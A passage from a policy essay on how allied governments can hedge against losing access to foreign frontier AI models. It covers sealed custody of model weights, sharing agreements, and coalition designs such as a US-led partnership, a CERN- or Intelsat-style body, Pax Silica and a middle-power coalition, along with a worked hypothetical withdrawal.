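A member might try to copy the weights for itself. Splitting the key protects the backup, but a working copy has to be decrypted inside a device before use, so its safety depends on that device's enclosure. If someone breaks in and copies the weights, nobody can undo the leak. The risk grows with the number of members. If each of ten members had a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10 per cent. A supplier would be more comfortable sharing an older model because a thief would gain less from it, but the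 ally would also gain less.

The supplier might also stop providing updates. If the members jointly controlled the firmware, their copies of the model would keep running. But they could not repair or retrain the model themselves, because the seals that prevent them from stealing the weights also prevent them from changing the weights. If someone found a new way around the model's safeguards, the members could only filter its inputs and outputs. In this respect an ordinary open-weight model is a better fallback, since its users can retrain it. The members would also need replacement devices that the original developer had approved to decrypt the model. But if 5 per cent of the devices failed each year, 77 per cent would still work after five years, and by then the model's age would be a bigger problem than the failed devices.

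Joint custody does not stop newer models from overtaking the shared one. Suppose Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 in allied custody when it released the model in June 2026. By early November, Anthropic had a newer version, and anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had done about as well as Mythos 5 in British tests on simulated networks. On that kind of work, the allies' copy would have been better than freely downloadable models for less than five months.

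### Why today's guarantee does not cover tomorrow's model

Once an ally has an irrevocable copy of a model, it no longer has to trust the supplier's promise to share that model. But the supplier controls each future model until it hands over a copy, so the commitment problem recurs with every release.

Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which the developer's chips would block deployment of a new model until they received proof that the developer had shared it. This would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model in escrow. They think states would more likely treat sharing as an expectation and enforce it by other means, possibly with the recipient paying a market price.

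A supplier could also follow the letter of such a rule while sharing less than its ally expected. It might hand over a weaker version, or keep its best model for internal use and never formally deploy it. The agreement would have to define which models count, which would mean guessing about systems that nobody has built.

A more modest agreement could require the developer to place each new model in custody within, say, 90 days of putting it on sale. The supplier could break the agreement at any release, but the ally would keep the previous model and lose only the improvement. Having that copy would also make a cut-off less useful as a threat. If it meant the supplier could extract a concession of only $3 billion instead of $5 billion, even the government with the lower *d* would do better to keep its promise.

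The effect would fade as the copy aged, especially for cyber defence. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will seek assured access to foreign models and hardware while building their own capacity. They would need some of that capacity even under a perfect sharing agreement, because an ally cannot use a sealed model without machines to run it.

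## What hedging implies for allied AI coalitions

Several proposals would have allies jointly train frontier models, protect their supply chains or buy AI. An ally thinking of joining needs to know what it would lose if the leader withdrew, and what the leader would lose if the ally left. It also needs to know who would physically hold the chips and weights, and whether it could keep its own fallback.

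### A project led by the United States

The deepest form of sharing would be a joint American and allied programme for training frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The members would agree on and run a pilot project, gradually increasing their investment as they learned from it. They would then bring in the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

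Belfield thinks such a project would be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single state. It could also move frontier training to a few heavily guarded sites. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels, and a developer at the third can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield notes that no company then met even that level.

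Access to advanced chips would be a main reason for allies to take part. Belfield pairs the partnership with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. An ally that fell out with the group might therefore lose access to chips for its own projects as well as its place in the shared one.

The leader would lose less if a member left. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run might need a five-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, which almost no company could afford. But American technology companies now invest on that scale themselves, so Washington needs less allied money than he assumed. It needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory, but American companies can already buy these without a joint project.

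Most of the chips and weights would probably be in the United States, where most AI compute already is. If Washington then withdrew, its allies would be in much the same position as Britain in 1946, which had experienced nuclear scientists but no production plants. Merging the remaining projects into the partnership would make this worse, because an ally would no longer have a separate developer to fall back on. An ally could reduce the risk by keeping its developer separate until it had seen how the United States behaved during the pilot, and by insisting that an allied company operate at least one large site.

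### CERN and Intelsat as models

Under other proposals, many countries would share one project and divide control of it more formally. Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Each member has one vote and pays according to its national income. In February 2025 the European Commission compared its planned AI gigafactories to "a CERN for AI".

CERN has coped well with departures. Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. A member that leaves loses its say in decisions and its privileged access to the machines, but it can still use the science because CERN publishes its results. A frontier AI project could offer the same only by publishing its model's weights, and few governments would pay billions for a model that their rivals could download. If the project kept the weights secret, a departing member would lose far more than Spain did.

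Intelsat, which began in 1964 as a joint venture to run communications satellites, is a closer match for a project with one dominant member. Countries voted in proportion to their shares. The American company Comsat started with 61 per cent but needed other members' votes for important decisions. In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, proposed Intelsat as a model for governing very advanced AI because it let the United States lead while giving its partners a real stake.

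Intelsat also had a rule about fallbacks. Under its permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, a member could set up a separate international satellite system, but first had to consult the other members to ensure that it would not interfere with Intelsat's satellites or cause Intelsat significant economic harm. The United States was stricter in practice. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed only on condition that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. This restriction strengthened the European case for a more ambitious fallback, an independent rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979.

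A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis goes further than either precedent. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work.) The ban on other projects is meant for safety, since competing developers might cut corners. But it would also leave a dependent ally with no legal way to build its own frontier model as a fallback, so the ally would need very strong guarantees about who held the consortium's model weights.

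### Pax Silica

Pax Silica already exists, and it requires much less of its members. The United States launched it in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it now includes 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean defends it but reports complaints that it is unfocused, is centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

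Members share investment opportunities, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) describes a platform called Pax Pass, meant to help valuable AI supplies move between members. It also reports $50 million in American foreign assistance, which would buy a reserve of about a thousand chips. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* undertake only to "endeavor" to open the full range of AI technology to trusted partners.

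Pax Silica has no pooled chips or model weights, so its members would lose little if Washington abandoned the coalition. They are more exposed to losing American chip licences and hosted models, which Washington can withdraw whether or not Pax Silica survives. Washington's loss from a departure depends on who leaves. Japan and South Korea would be hard to replace, and Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need.

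On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement on protecting AI technology. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on two categories to protect. The first is sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how, whose theft could give a hostile power a military advantage or too much economic leverage. The second is infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. Five working groups will try to turn the agreement into practical cooperation.

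The declaration creates no treaty-like obligations or automatic trade measures (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The signatories committed to protecting technology from outsiders but made no comparable promise to supply one another. Within days of the signing, a new Commerce Department rule required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the UAE, both signatories. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, although their companies hold two of the tightest chokepoints in the supply chain.

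A member could justify a fallback by quoting the declaration, in which the signatories agreed that reducing excessive dependence through diversified, trusted supply would make them all more resilient. The passage was presumably written with China in mind, but the same reasoning applies to depending on one American developer.

American officials may not accept that reading. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Officials wrote that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change.

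Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that started in July with 29 founding members. No other country is known to have joined both. By mid-August, Kazakhstan was under growing pressure to choose between them, according to *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026). The country is a traditional hedger because it has no defence treaty with the United States, so American alarm about it does not show how Washington would treat Japan, which has one.

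But the draft never mentions China. Brookings argues that the wording could also cover independent efforts among America's allies that are unrelated to China. A shared European and Japanese training run would duplicate American work. Washington would decide whether the run's "expectations conflict" with those of Pax Silica, so an ally planning such a project has good reason to ask for a written answer first.

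### Coalitions without the United States

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool resources in a modular coalition, in which each country contributes only to the parts that suit it. Members would stay in Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's. The coalition would concentrate on AI for machines and industry, particularly in power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

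The unusually explicit rules on hedging would let members run national projects and work with American or Chinese companies, but not divert shared assets or accept arrangements that endangered the coalition's security. A member that stopped contributing would lose access to shared models and subsidised computing, and long-term purchasing commitments would give members another reason to stay. Large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single country could dominate or stall the coalition.

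No member would hold all of the coalition's resources, so one departure should do limited damage. If Japan left, the others would lose its robotics data and much of its engineering skill, but could continue the work elsewhere. The members would still import their most advanced chips, so the greatest danger is that the United States, which is outside the coalition, could stop deliveries to all of them at once.

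A coalition would also be short of money. Brookings thinks a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes can plausibly provide tens of billions. It contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet, a duty to deliver aircraft and customers with binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced years of standards work and no serious competitor to the American companies. Even a well-run coalition would be slow. Europe's first gigafactories should open around mid-2028, and Noetra, the Japanese venture that Brookings would build the first joint project around, plans its robotics model for about 2030. Members would need another fallback until then.

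The EU and Canada have a looser partnership. In December 2025 they signed a memorandum on AI that covers adoption by industry and cooperation on computing infrastructure. Between them they have Mistral, Cohere and ASML. But they don't share a pool of chips or model weights, so if either side lost interest, the other would mostly lose plans and contacts rather than working systems. Canada is outside Pax Silica, so it is freer than Japan or South Korea to join a project that Washington considers duplicative, though it is almost as exposed to American pressure in general.

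### Bargaining for imports

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to build frontier models and negotiate better terms for importing them. He argues that they need the best models because their companies will compete with foreign firms that have them, and because hackers will use stolen models or open ones close to the frontier. Most countries now import AI through consumer subscriptions, APIs and open weights. None of these gives a government much say over prices, data or continued supply.

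Leicht would put national framework agreements above these private contracts. A government would negotiate directly with a developer for the models its agencies use, and obtain guarantees that also covered the country's businesses. OpenAI already signs agreements with governments under its Stargate name, but most are narrow. The closest example Leicht gives is the technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which has stalled.

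Importers would spread their purchases over several developers and data centres, and keep some high-security sites at home for military and intelligence work. They would also bargain together, using whatever the AI industry needs from them as leverage. Leicht accepts that no country can fully protect itself against a complete cut-off. He thinks a state that ran its whole economy on its own models and machines would go bankrupt before a cut-off happened.

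The supplier keeps the weights in most of these arrangements, so an importer that relied only on such arrangements would have very little left after a cut-off. Leicht calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The June 2026 shutdown did neither, so a government can't assume that a supplier will stop service only as a last resort.

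Leicht and Brookings disagree mostly about whether middle powers should put large sums into shared training and industrial AI. Like Leicht, Brookings expects members to keep buying American AI, and it sees little point in copying a general-purpose model that anyone can download. Leicht's approach costs less and provides better models immediately. The coalition Brookings proposes would leave its members with more if the imports stopped, provided it had delivered something by then.

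The table compares the designs. Several entries are inferences, because few of the proposals cover withdrawal in detail.

| Design | If the leader withdraws, members lose | If a member leaves, the leader loses | Who holds chips and weights | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led partnership | The shared model and most of the compute | Some money, skills and political support | Mostly the United States | At risk once members fold in their own projects |
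| CERN or Intelsat model | Access to the shared sites; the weights too, unless members have copies | Money and votes | The project, at sites in host countries | Allowed after consultation under Intelsat's rules; banned at the frontier under the 2023 consortium proposal |
| Pax Silica | Investment projects and political standing | Minerals, chip supplies or matching export controls | Each country's own companies | Unclear; the draft letter could exclude rival coalitions |
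| Middle-power coalition | One member's share of the money, data and skills | Much the same | Spread among members, using imported chips | Allowed, if they do not use shared assets |
| Negotiated imports | Hosted models at once; new chips as well in a full cut-off | Revenue and a customer's goodwill | The supplier holds most weights; some chips are in the importing country | Encouraged |

### Does hedging weaken a coalition?

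A member that pays for its own fallback has less to give to the shared project. It also shows its partners that it expects them to fail, and it may create another place where secrets can leak. If this is right, a coalition should ask its members to commit fully.

The size of the financial problem depends on the fallback. Suppose five members share a project that costs €10 billion a year. At the invented prices used earlier, stored open weights and the machines to run them would cost each member €30 million, or €150 million in total, which is 1.5 per cent of the shared budget. Five national models at €600 million each would cost €3 billion, or 30 per cent, and would also compete for the few engineers who know how to train a large model. The objection therefore applies mainly to national models.

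A fallback is more likely to signal doubt if a member chose to build it. If one country out of five quietly builds a reserve, the other four may wonder what it knows, but they would learn nothing from it if the coalition's charter required all five to have one. Washington also seems to tolerate more hedging than the draft letter implies, since it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan and South Korea while all three were paying for national AI programmes. None of those programmes tries to replace American frontier models, however, and Washington might be less tolerant of a joint project that did.

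A fallback creates a leak risk only if it contains something secret. Someone who stole a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 would learn nothing about the coalition's own work. A spare copy of the shared model does create another target, and there is a strong case for limiting such copies. But secrets can also leak without any hedging, as when Klaus Fuchs passed American and British bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working inside the joint wartime project at Los Alamos. Placing a rival's equipment close to shared technology is a more worrying hedge, which is why Turkey lost access to the F-35 after buying Russian missiles.

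Another objection is that a fallback makes it easier for a member to leave. A member with a good enough model of its own might stop contributing, or threaten to leave whenever it loses a vote. Brookings would make access depend on continued contributions, which discourages this as long as the shared model is clearly better than the fallback. If the shared model falls behind those that members can download for free, the coalition will struggle to keep them, whether or not it forbids hedging.

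### When a fallback makes joining safer

The opposite argument is that allies will pool more if they can survive the coalition's collapse. Let *B* be the yearly value of membership to an ally after its contributions. With *p* again the yearly chance of a withdrawal and *L*<sub>0</sub> the loss without a fallback, an ally that has none should join only if

*B* > *pL*<sub>0</sub>.

With a fallback that costs *c* a year and cuts the loss to *L*<sub>1</sub>, it should join if

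*B* > *pL*<sub>1</sub> + *c*.

Suppose membership is worth €500 million a year to an ally, but a withdrawal would cost it €20 billion because it has moved its services to the shared model. Without a fallback, the ally should stay out if it thinks the yearly chance of withdrawal is above 2.5 per cent. Storing the model's weights for €30 million a year would reduce the loss to €12 billion and raise that limit to 3.9 per cent. If the ally's estimate fell between the two figures, the fallback would make joining worthwhile and the leader would gain a member.

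This assumes that fear of withdrawal keeps allies out. That fear isn't enough to keep them out of loose coalitions, since the EU joined Pax Silica after failing to get any guarantee of chips or models. Joining required little of the EU, which kept all its own projects. The fear has mattered more when an ally would have had to give something up, as when de Gaulle turned down Polaris partly to keep the French programme going. A US-led partnership that absorbed its members' developers would require that kind of sacrifice.

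The argument also depends on the leader tolerating the ally's fallback. If the leader responds by sharing less, *B* falls and the ally may end up worse off than if it had joined without a fallback. A hedging spiral could start inside a coalition this way. The safest time to agree on which fallbacks are allowed is before the project begins, while the leader still wants signatures. A charter could allow open weights and domestic machines without conditions, require notice of large national training runs, as Intelsat did for separate satellites, and keep rivals' equipment away from shared sites.

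### A hypothetical withdrawal

Suppose five allies pool 100,000 AI chips and agree to spend $10 billion over three years. The leader provides 60,000 chips and $6 billion, and each of the other four provides 10,000 chips and $1 billion. One of the four makes memory chips, another makes chipmaking machines, and a third has a small AI developer. The fourth has cheap energy and plenty of money but few engineers.

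After eighteen months the members have trained one good model and are halfway through training a better one. A new government takes office in the leading country, withdraws from the project and stops exports of new chips to the other four. By then each of them has paid $500 million and supplied chips worth another $300 million to $500 million.

Under a centralised version of the US-led partnership, the leader's companies run every site and hold the only copies of the weights. One site, with 20,000 chips, is in the energy-rich country. Under the modular coalition's rules, adapted here to include the same leader, each member keeps its chips at home and holds a full copy of every finished model.

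| | Centralised partnership | Modular coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80,000 working chips at home, both models, and control of the locks on the other 20,000 | 60,000 chips and a copy of the finished model |
| Memory maker | No shared chips or weights; can slow memory shipments within weeks or months | 10,000 chips, the finished model and the same leverage |
| Equipment maker | No shared chips or weights; its leverage may take months or years to work | 10,000 chips, the finished model and the same leverage |
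| Ally with a small developer | No shared chips or weights, but returning engineers and its own older model | 10,000 chips, the finished model and people who can improve it |
| Energy-rich ally | 20,000 locked chips on its soil, no usable weights and few people to replace them | 10,000 chips and the finished model, but it needs help to run them |

In the centralised version, ministries in all four countries lose the shared model on the first day. The small developer's home country copes best, because it can run its older model or a downloaded one on whatever machines it has outside the project. The energy-rich ally could seize the locked site or cut its power, but neither would restore the ally's service. All four can refuse to pay the second $500 million, but getting back the first would take a lawsuit or a negotiation with a government that has just broken its word.

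In the modular version, nothing stops on the first day. Each member has enough chips to run about 150 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, at the deployment size Moonshot recommends. Finishing the half-trained model is harder. The four have 40,000 chips left between them, so a run that would have taken 100 days on the full pool would take about 250, even if the chips worked together equally well. It would probably take longer, because chips in a training run constantly exchange data, and spreading them over several countries slows the work. Keeping the chips at home would have slowed the members' training in this way since the project began.

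A year later the finished model would matter much less, because anyone could download one as good if open-weight developers kept up their recent pace. An ally from the centralised project could run it if it had the machines, but the missing chips would be harder to replace while the export ban lasted. An ally that can win only one concession from the leader should therefore usually ask to keep its chips at home under its own operators, and rely on open weights for the model. Cyber defence is an exception, because the ally may most need the best model in the few months before open-weight models catch up.

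The leader, looking at the same table, would worry about a member leaving. Under the modular rules, an ally whose new government moved towards China would keep 10,000 chips and a complete frontier model. That is a good reason for the leader to refuse to give members ordinary copies of the weights. It is a weaker reason to hold everyone's chips, since 10,000 are too few to compete at the frontier. If sealed devices become reliable enough, members could keep their chips and run the shared model on them without being able to copy it.
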